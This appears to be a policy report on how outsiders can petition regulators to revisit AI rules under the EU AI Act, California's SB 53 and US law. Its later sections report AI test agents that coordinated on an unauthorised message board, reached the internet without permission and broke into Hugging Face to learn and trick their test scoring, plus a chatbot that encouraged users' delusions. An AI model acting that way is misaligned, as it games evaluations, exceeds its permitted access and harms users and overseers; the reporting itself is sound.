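In February 2021 a coalition of digital rights groups called Reclaim Your Face began collecting signatures for a European citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance in the EU, such as cameras that identify everyone who walks through a square. It had gathered roughly 80,000 signatures when the initiative closed in 2022, more than most failed initiatives but far below the million required, so the European Commission did not have to reply.

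The AI Act now restricts some of what the campaign opposed. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The initiative deserves little credit for the original restriction, which the Commission proposed two months after the campaign started collecting signatures. The campaigners also lobbied the European Parliament, which voted in 2023 for a stricter ban than the one in the final law. They may have had more influence through lobbying than through the initiative, because members of Parliament could take up their arguments without waiting for a million signatures.

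### What so few cases can show

| Petitioner | Request | Evidence or support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 2020 | FTC rule on AI in commerce | Harms in hiring, credit, healthcare and housing | No known decision after almost seven years |
| Reclaim Your Face, 2021 | EU ban on biometric mass surveillance | About 80,000 signatures | Closed without a reply |
| Clinical Decision Support Coalition, 2023 | Withdrawal of FDA guidance on software | Legal argument | Looser guidance after almost three years |
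| Public Citizen, 2023 (first petition) | FEC action on deceptive deepfakes | Spread of political deepfakes | Failed on a 3–3 vote |
| Public Citizen, 2023 (second petition) | FEC rule on deceptive deepfakes | Two recent deepfakes, one outside the FEC's remit | Refused after 14 months, with non-binding guidance |
| Gonzalez, 2025 | FTC rule on disclosing AI pricing and profiling | An invented example | No known decision by late November 2026, but a draft policy statement on pricing |
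| Harrison.ai, 2025 | Exemption from FDA review for some radiology AI | Past clearances and few reports of harm | Refused after 161 days |

Five of the US petitions sought a rule or an exemption, and agencies have granted none of them. This is weak evidence that agencies are especially hostile to petitions about AI. The agencies in Walters's study granted about 22% of petitions on all subjects. If each of the five had had the same chance, the probability of all five failing would have been about 29%. The evidence is weaker still because Public Citizen made much the same request twice and the FTC could still grant two of the others.

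The cases also include only those that became public. An agency that does not publish the petitions it receives could have received others about AI and lost them, as the EPA's waste office lost petitions about waste.

Harrison.ai got the most thorough answer, and got it in 161 days, while Public Citizen waited fourteen months for an answer to its second petition. Harrison.ai was also the only petitioner whose request would have been granted automatically if the agency had done nothing. That probably explains the speed, though a request for a specific exemption is also easier to answer than a request for rules on all commercial AI. Automatic approval is dangerous, however, because if the FDA had taken three weeks longer, the software would have become exempt from review without anyone deciding that the exemption was safe.

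The FEC and the FTC both preferred non-binding statements to rules. Officials can issue these quickly and revise them as the technology changes, which is an advantage with AI. But officials can also withdraw them quickly, and a company that ignores one has not broken any new law. A policy statement may be enough for a petitioner who mainly wants the regulator to state its position, but Public Citizen did not get one on the question it cared about most.

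None of the petitioners clearly told an agency about a harm it had not heard of. The deepfakes were already in the news, the FTC had begun looking at personalised pricing before Gonzalez wrote to it, and the FDA knew more about failed applications than Harrison.ai did. None of the petitions concerned the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody in these cases gave a regulator test results showing that a model could do something the regulator's rules assumed was impossible, so the cases don't show how an agency would respond to that kind of evidence.

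## Which AI rules can outsiders already ask to have reopened?

A researcher with such test results could send them to officials in Brussels or California today, but in most cases nobody would have to reply. The EU's AI Act and the newer American state laws give outsiders several ways to report a problem, but almost all of them can lead only to a case against one company. Officials review some rules on a timetable, but outsiders cannot make them start a review early.

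### What the AI Act allows

National market surveillance authorities, which also check other products on sale, enforce the EU AI Act for most AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring software. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces it for general-purpose models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI in the largest online platforms. It did not change Articles 7, 52, 85, 89, 90 or 112, which contain most of the Act's complaint and review procedures.

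| Article | Who can use it | Must officials answer? | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Any person or organisation | Not under the Act itself | An investigation of one company |
| 89 | Businesses that build on someone else's general-purpose model | No | An investigation of the model's developer |
| 90 | The scientific panel, by majority vote | No | An investigation, or stricter duties for one model |
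| 75(2a) | National authorities | Yes, within four months | An investigation of one company |
| 52(2) | A developer whose model passes the compute threshold | Yes, but with no deadline | An exemption for one model |
| 52(5) | A developer whose model the Commission has singled out | The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess | Lighter duties for one model |
| 7 and 112 | The Commission, on its own initiative | It reports to the European Parliament and the member states' governments | New high-risk uses, or a proposal to amend the Act |

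### Complaints about a company

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The Act sets no deadline and does not require a reply. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, notes that the Act gives people fewer rights than other EU laws such as the GDPR, which protects personal data. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, someone who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

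Since 2 December 2026, victims of nudification apps can use Article 85 to complain about the apps' makers. But complainants have to allege an infringement, so the article doesn't help someone who thinks the Act permits too much. For example, a researcher might find that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOPs can help someone make a biological weapon. The duties for models with systemic risk may not apply to that model, so its developer may not have broken them.

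Some complaints also have to wait, because the Act's rules for the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 may then help complainants gather evidence. It lets people affected by a decision based on most of these systems ask the organisation that used the system what part AI played.

The AI Office "may" use its powers after an Article 85 complaint about a system it now supervises, under Article 75a(2). By contrast, if a national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a violation and asks the AI Office to assess the matter under Article 75(2a), the Office must say within four months whether it will act or explain why not. If it acts, it must keep the authority informed. An outsider with a good case about a chatbot may therefore do better to persuade a national authority to take it up, although the authority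 does not have to pass on the answer to the outsider.

Under the Act, only "downstream providers", businesses that build their own products on a general-purpose model, have a specific right to complain about the model's developer. Article 89, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires them to name the developer and set out the facts and the provisions they think it broke. A company that sells legal research software built on another firm's model could file such a complaint. It may see faults that outsiders cannot, but it depends on the developer for access, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

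### The scientific panel

Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 people when all 60 seats are filled.

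Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. It can therefore act on a smaller model without first changing an outdated compute threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results and the number of users as well as computing power. A researcher with evidence about a smaller model would do best to convince panel members, who are mostly academics but have no duty to consider what outsiders send them.

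The Commission has no duty to act on an alert either. According to Recital 163, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals only explain a law's purpose, and Article 90 itself says that the Commission "may" use its powers.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on a scientific panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained full powers a year later. The Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

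The panel does not appear to have issued an alert since. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI companies losing control of their models, and met again on 23 November. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel nor the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions an alert. The panel did help write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether any had affected the EU.

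The Commission had already begun asking questions without an alert. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed well-publicised hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The press raised the alarm in this case, but that doesn't work for a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used.

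Campaigners who want the Commission to go further have had to write open letters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes one from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups asked EU leaders, who do not have to answer the letter, to make sure the Commission follows its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

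### What companies can ask for

A developer whose model passes the compute threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 52(2) lets it argue at the same time that its model is unusual and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer has not supported it well enough, so the developer gets a decision of some kind.

Developers can also request a reassessment if the Commission has designated their model under Article 52(4). Article 52(5) lets them do so six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal to change the decision. The request must contain detailed new reasons that have arisen since the designation. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess, and it has no deadline. Outsiders have no equivalent right to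 ask the Commission to add a model to the list or restore one it removed.

Companies facing a penalty have much stronger rights. Under Article 75c, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules, and Article 75d gives the company access to the AI Office's file, except for confidential information and internal documents. Article 101 gives developers of general-purpose models a similar right to be heard. In both cases, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act gives complainants none of these rights, just as End the Cage Age's organisers had no right to see the Commission's file.

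Some of that difference is fair, because a company that may have to pay 3% of its worldwide turnover needs a chance to defend itself. But in effect, only companies can challenge a decision they dislike. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, anyone else has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, and few researchers or campaign groups could.

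Article 75b, one of the new provisions, may help outsiders. It allows the AI Office to close a case in return for binding promises from the company, and to reopen it "upon request or on its own initiative" if the facts change materially. It does not specify who can make the request. Suppose a company promised certain safeguards because its chatbot seemed unable to write working attack software, and a researcher then showed that it could. The researcher could ask the AI Office to reopen the case, but the Office could refuse.

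Even this would reopen only a decision about one company. Companies have stronger rights in their own cases than outsiders do, but neither can require the Commission to reconsider the threshold or the list of bans.

### The Commission's own reviews

The Commission can change some of the rules without new legislation. Article 7 lets it add, modify or remove high-risk uses in Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already listed and be at least as risky as the existing uses. Article 51(3) lets the Commission update the compute threshold. Under Article 97, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such a change within three months, or six if either extends the period. Outsiders can lobby all three institutions, as companies do.

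Article 112(1) requires the Commission to review the ban list and the uses in Annex III every year. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", and the AI Office must develop a "participative" method. Outsiders can therefore expect to be consulted but not to receive an answer.

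The yearly review does not cover the compute threshold. The first scheduled review that would cover it is a review of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029. The Commission has no earlier deadline for deciding whether to update the threshold.

The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. It drew on a public consultation in the summer of 2025, which received 547 responses. Of the 409 from organisations, 150 were from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society groups and only five from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed changes to the list of high-risk uses.

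The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in an OECD database. Software compiles the database mostly from news coverage, so it would miss harms that journalists had not reported. The Commission acknowledged that the records were incomplete and often too short to classify. About 30% seemed relevant enough to examine in detail.

From all this, the Commission identified one possible gap in the ban list: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The existing bans cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but these images harm people without manipulating them. The review cannot have contributed much to the new ban, because Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which they adopted seven weeks later.

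The Commission deferred action on most other concerns and chose to monitor them. One member state and many respondents worried about chatbots that offer mental health support. The Commission accepted that most of these would not count as high-risk under the current list, but wanted to see how the existing rules worked before changing it. Another member state suggested banning AI systems meant to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably covered them. Three months later, it was asking AI companies about hacking incidents. The ban might not have covered general-purpose models, which nobody designs specifically to write malware, but the case shows how a review based on evidence up to May 2025 can become outdated.

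Monitoring was a reasonable choice for rules that had barely begun to apply. The report also helps outsiders by explaining what would persuade the Commission. Adding a high-risk use requires a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, so new technology or public concern is not enough. A new ban requires a practice that conflicts with EU values or fundamental rights and that existing EU law does not adequately address. But an American who petitions to protect a rare plant gets a decision on that plant, whereas the Commission dealt with suggestions to ban AI-generated political personas and voice clones in consumer apps in a single footnote.

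### California

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, has a reporting channel for outsiders and a yearly review, but the two are separate. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires the Office of Emergency Services to let both developers and members of the public report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not entitle members of the public to a reply.

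The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a researcher who showed that a smaller model could help with a weapon would have nothing to report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary.

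Some employees of large developers have more recourse than the public. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger anonymously within the company, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation.

The yearly review is stronger than the EU's in one respect, because it covers the compute threshold. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the state legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature does not have to follow the recommendations, but the researcher at least has a date to aim for and a department that must consider such input.

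California also has a general petition right that is much firmer than the federal one. Section 11340.6 of the Government Code lets any interested person ask a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. Under section 11340.7, the agency must, within 30 days, either refuse in writing, with reasons on the merits, or schedule a public hearing. The petitioner then has 60 days to ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency must answer that request on the same terms. The agency must publish its decision. The federal agencies in Walters's study usually took many months to answer petitions.

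The right covers regulations, not statutes. Someone could use it to challenge the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions about consumers, or the Civil Rights Council's 2025 rules on automated hiring. Both sets of rules address the harms that EPIC raised with the Federal Trade Commission in 2020, and a Californian could get a reasoned answer about them in a month. But the 10²⁶ threshold is in SB 53 itself, so only the legislature, or voters through a ballot initiative, can change it.

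### New York, Illinois and Colorado

Other states' general petition laws are weaker. In Illinois, which has its own law on frontier AI, SB 315, any interested person can ask an agency to make or change a rule under section 5-145 of the state's Administrative Procedure Act. If the agency has not started a rulemaking within 30 days, the law treats the request as refused, the opposite of the rule that applied to Harrison.ai. The petitioner may never learn the agency's reasons.

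Section 24-4-103(7) of the Colorado Revised Statutes gives any interested person the right to petition but leaves the response to the agency's discretion. When an agency begins a rulemaking, it must consider all related petitions in the same proceeding.

The Colorado Department of Law is writing rules under two laws passed in 2026, one on automated decision-making (SB 26-189) and one on chatbot safety (HB 26-1263). EPIC and two other consumer and children's groups filed comments on the draft rules on 26 October. They welcomed the direction of the rules on automated decisions but warned that many of them would let the organisations using these systems avoid responsibility for harm. If the department adopts the rules anyway, both the groups and the companies can petition it to amend them.

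New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, assigns an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Section 204 of the State Administrative Procedure Act allows anyone to petition a New York agency for a ruling on how a rule or law applies to particular facts. Such a ruling could settle whether a certain model is covered, but it would not change the rule. Section 202-d requires agencies to review most of their rules at set intervals and invite comments, so any rules the new office makes should eventually be reviewed without a petition.

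These state petition laws treat companies and outsiders the same. Companies have an advantage if a petitioner has to show standing to challenge a refusal, and they also have lawyers who know which agency to write to.

### The federal gap

The APA's general petition right applies to AI only where Congress has given an agency power over the subject. The FDA could rule on Harrison.ai's petition because it regulates medical devices. No agency has general power over the most capable AI models, so none could grant a petition for a national limit on them.

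The APA gave outsiders no right to petition for a change to the federal compute threshold that existed from 2023 to 2025, because President Biden set it by executive order. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. A petitioner could have written to the Commerce Department, which had to carry out the order, but the department could not have changed the President's instructions.

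Another set of federal thresholds determines which advanced AI chips companies need a licence to export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these thresholds, which also go out of date as chips improve. But Congress exempted export controls from the APA's sections on rulemaking, petitions and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Anyone can still send the bureau a request, but the APA does not require it to reply.

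Congress could fill some of the gap by passing one of the bills now before it, such as the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. If a new law gave an agency power to write rules for AI developers, the APA's petition right would cover those rules automatically, unless Congress excluded them as it did export controls. Congress would have to write any fixed deadline for answering petitions into the new law itself. If it also wrote the compute threshold into the statute, as California did, the agency could not change the number even if it agreed with a researcher's petition.

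## Which AI harms and capability jumps could outsiders see first?

Even where an agency can change an AI rule, a petition gives it new information only if someone outside has seen the problem. Wildlife and car-defect petitions were most useful when petitioners could see the harm without the regulator's help. AI problems vary widely in how easily outsiders can see them. Users can read what a chatbot writes to them, but hardly anyone outside a company can observe a model it has not released.

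The table sorts recent events by who was in a position to observe them.

| Kind of problem | Event | Who could see it first | When an outsider could have filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users of a released product | ChatGPT conversations that fed delusions | Users and their relatives, though lawsuits allege that OpenAI had earlier warnings | March 2025 |
| Harm spread thinly over many people | The total number of users affected in this way | The companies, which hold the records | Not yet, with evidence of scale |
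| Ability measurable on a public model | Claude Opus 4.6's hacking ability | Any researcher with access to the model | February 2026 |
| Ability inside a company | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic | 26 March 2026, after a leak |
| Incident inside a company | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI staff saw early signs, and Hugging Face found the intrusion | 16 July 2026 |

### Harms to users

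In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not been able to find a contact number for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* describes her complaint, using FTC records that reporters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In April a user in Virginia reportedly went without sleep for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT invented a plot to kill the user. Gizmodo could not check the accounts because the FTC had removed the complainants' names.

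None of these complainants had a right to an answer. In June 2025, one in Florida asked the FTC to push for clear warnings about the psychological risks of AI. The request resembled a petition for rulemaking, which the agency would have had to answer, but it was filed through the complaints system.

Families and state governments have taken legal action against OpenAI. PolitiFact reports that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over their son Adam's death by suicide. Two advocacy groups filed seven more suits in California that November. Florida sued in June 2026, and several other states subpoenaed the company that month. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond constructively and already had measures to protect its customers.

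Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of promising safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

The eight suits came nineteen months after the Utah complaint. If the woman had petitioned for a rule and waited the median time in Walters's study, she would have received an answer at about the time the states sued. That answer could at most have been a decision to start making a rule, whereas the states can use their lawsuits to obtain OpenAI's internal documents.

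OpenAI may have known about the risks before its users did. The November suits allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida's attorney general also accused the company of suppressing safety warnings, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Even if OpenAI already knew, complaints to the FTC would still have been useful to a regulator that had no access to the company's files.

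### Harms spread thinly

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, when the chatbot had roughly 700 million weekly users, or one complaint for every 7.5 million users. Some complaints came from people who could not cancel a subscription, and one came from a person whose dog fell ill after ChatGPT gave bad feeding instructions.

If one weekly user in 10,000 had a breakdown like the one in Utah, that would be 70,000 people. Even if all 93 complaints had been about breakdowns, the FTC would have heard from about one in 750 of those people. The true rate of breakdowns could be far higher or lower, and the FTC could not work it out from its complaints.

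FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a wider records request that turned up about 200 complaints against major AI companies by September 2025. Car owners file far more complaints each year, probably because they have a well-known place to report a faulty car. Chatbot users had only a general consumer complaints system.

Health researchers had no better figures. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it was too early for definitive data on how often people had these experiences, and the numbers it gave came from the companies. Anthropic, for example, had said that 3% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were emotional or therapeutic. That figure is a poor guide to harm, because an emotional conversation may not be harmful. Counting the harmful ones would require a sample of private conversations, which only the companies have.

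Incident databases miss different harms. The OECD's database, which the European Commission used in its yearly review of the AI Act, draws mostly on news coverage, so it will pick up a death that leads to a lawsuit. It will probably miss someone who followed a chatbot's poor tax advice, a harm the states also mention in their suits, because that person may never discover the mistake and would be unlikely to make the news. The FTC's complaints include small harms, but only from people who realised something had gone wrong and knew where to write. The public learned of these complaints because journalists asked for the records.

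Officials also receive false reports that contain useful information. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes a man named Brooks whom a chatbot had convinced he was on the verge of greatness. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them about what he thought was coming, and neither replied. The agencies lost nothing by ignoring the warning itself, which was part of a delusion, but it was worth knowing that a chatbot had led him to send it.

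Etienne Brisson recognised the pattern when he met Brooks on Reddit, because his uncle had been through something similar. An official who received Brooks's letter as a petition would probably have rejected it in a sentence. Someone has to read many such messages together to see the pattern.

### Abilities that researchers can test

Researchers can see much more clearly what released models can do, because they can pay for access, test the models on a series of problems and publish the results. For example, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, AI models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump when it came out in February 2026.

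The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A petitioner could have cited that figure the same month, added new tests of Opus 4.6, and asked an agency to reopen any rule based on the assumption that models were poor at hacking.

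Tests become less useful as models improve. For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to check whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April, was as big an advance as the company said. On several of the benchmarks, the best models already scored close to the maximum, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview until newer, harder tests separated them. Some early comparisons had also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. A petitioner who relied on the old benchmarks would have told an agency that there had been no jump in capability.

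Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, which means turning known software flaws into working attacks. The 90% confidence interval is three to thirteen months.

It was harder to tell whether the model was also much better at finding new flaws, because no public benchmark could still distinguish the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at the serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they may have found more flaws by searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

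The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, training compute is a poor guide to at least one dangerous ability, which matters to anyone who wants to change a compute threshold. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it without help, so an agency would want to check how AISLE ran its test. It could do that without any company's permission, because anyone can download the models.

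### Abilities that the developer sees first

Outside researchers could not test Mythos Preview in the same way. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The public heard of it on 26 March, and only because Anthropic had left descriptions of it in a publicly searchable data store. A spokesperson then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the company was testing a model that was "a step change" in performance.

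*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the store held close to 3,000 files. The files included a draft blog post that described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

The leak gave outsiders twelve days' notice, after a month in which only Anthropic and those it told had known. A petitioner could have filed on 26 March with a draft blog post as evidence. After 7 April petitioners had much more to cite, but most of it came from Anthropic, which sceptics suspected of exaggerating. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, while some security specialists thought the reaction overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s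 Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

Independent evidence came from people Anthropic had given access to. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence appeared on 11 June, more than nine weeks after the announcement. By then, Anthropic had released a model of the same class to everyone.

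That release did not let outsiders measure the ability either. According to its report, Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A researcher with a Fable 5 account could look for holes in the safeguards but could not easily find out what the model would do without them.

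Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, avoid that difficulty. Uren (2026) argued in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, that progress in these models had overtaken the argument about restricting Mythos. When an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of ability, any researcher can prove it to a regulator, but criminals can use the model from the same day.

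### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

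Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know whose system was responsible but had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the company's role in the attack, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Forlini (2026) reports these events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

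An outsider could therefore have filed on 16 July, but only about an attack by an unknown system. From late May until Hugging Face detected the intrusion earlier that week, only OpenAI employees could have warned a regulator. Fortune (2026) noted that on 24 July neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

The fullest outside account came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how their test would be scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

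OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. It could also redact the report, though METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR wants investigators to have much more access after such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. No petitioner could do any of this, but the published facts about the incident would be enough evidence to petition for a rule that gives independent investigators such access.

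All of this took place inside a company, yet the eight states cited OpenAI's admission in their lawsuits twelve weeks later. Iowa also brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### Petition speed and model speed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. The median wait for an answer in Walters's study was 573 days, nine times as long. At that pace, someone who petitioned on the day of the Mythos announcement would get an answer on 1 November 2027. A quarter of the answers came within 264 days, which in this case would mean by late December 2026. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition on radiology software in 161 days, still two and a half times the gap between the two models.

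If hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would increase sixteenfold in 573 days. Under the AI Security Institute's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, it would increase about fivefold. By the spring of 2026, the newest models had outpaced both estimates, although it was unclear whether this was a lasting trend or a single jump.

An AI regulator might be quicker than the agencies Walters studied, and governments have moved faster without a petition. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew them. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after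 a two-week government standoff* that the models were back the next day. Officials did not need an outsider to alert them, because Anthropic had already publicly warned about the models' hacking ability.

A slow answer to a petition does less damage when the petition's argument doesn't depend on one model. A petition to restrict Mythos Preview would have been out of date by June, but one arguing that compute thresholds ignore the computation a model uses to answer questions would have been as valid after Fable 5 as before. Newer models might well have provided better examples.

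### People who know early

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that some outsiders do learn of problems early, and a right to an answer would give them somewhere to take what they know. Several software companies used Mythos Preview before the general release. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged it as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If one of these companies had concluded that a rule was obsolete, it could have filed a petition, and officials would have had to consider its evidence. METR's researchers learned things at OpenAI that no regulator had published. The OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May knew more than the company's security leaders.

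On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the automation of AI research.

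*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes the letter's full text and lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. By one rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more openness about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally, arguing that the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information. His colleague Micah Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse significantly more dangerous.

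The statement contains no test results or descriptions of incidents, which limits its value as evidence. Employees who put such details in a public petition would probably breach their confidentiality agreements. California's law lets some of them report dangers anonymously inside their company, but those internal reports do not reach a regulator who has to respond. Employees' early knowledge may therefore not reach regulators even if employees have a right to petition.

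The signatories' independence is also open to question. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so a regulator would have to ask how much it reflected employees' fears and how much it served their employers' interests. Many signatories work on safety and may have signed because they were worried. But a large developer can tolerate rules on pacing more easily than a newcomer trying to catch up.

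The statement would have failed as a petition for rulemaking in any case, because the employees who signed it wanted government support for new tools and did not propose a rule. They could have asked for something narrower, such as a rule requiring developers to tell a regulator when an unreleased model exceeds a set score on a hacking test. An agency with power over AI developers would have had to answer that request. The employees addressed their statement to the US government as a whole, where no official had a duty to reply.

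## How would a petition right for AI rules have to be designed?

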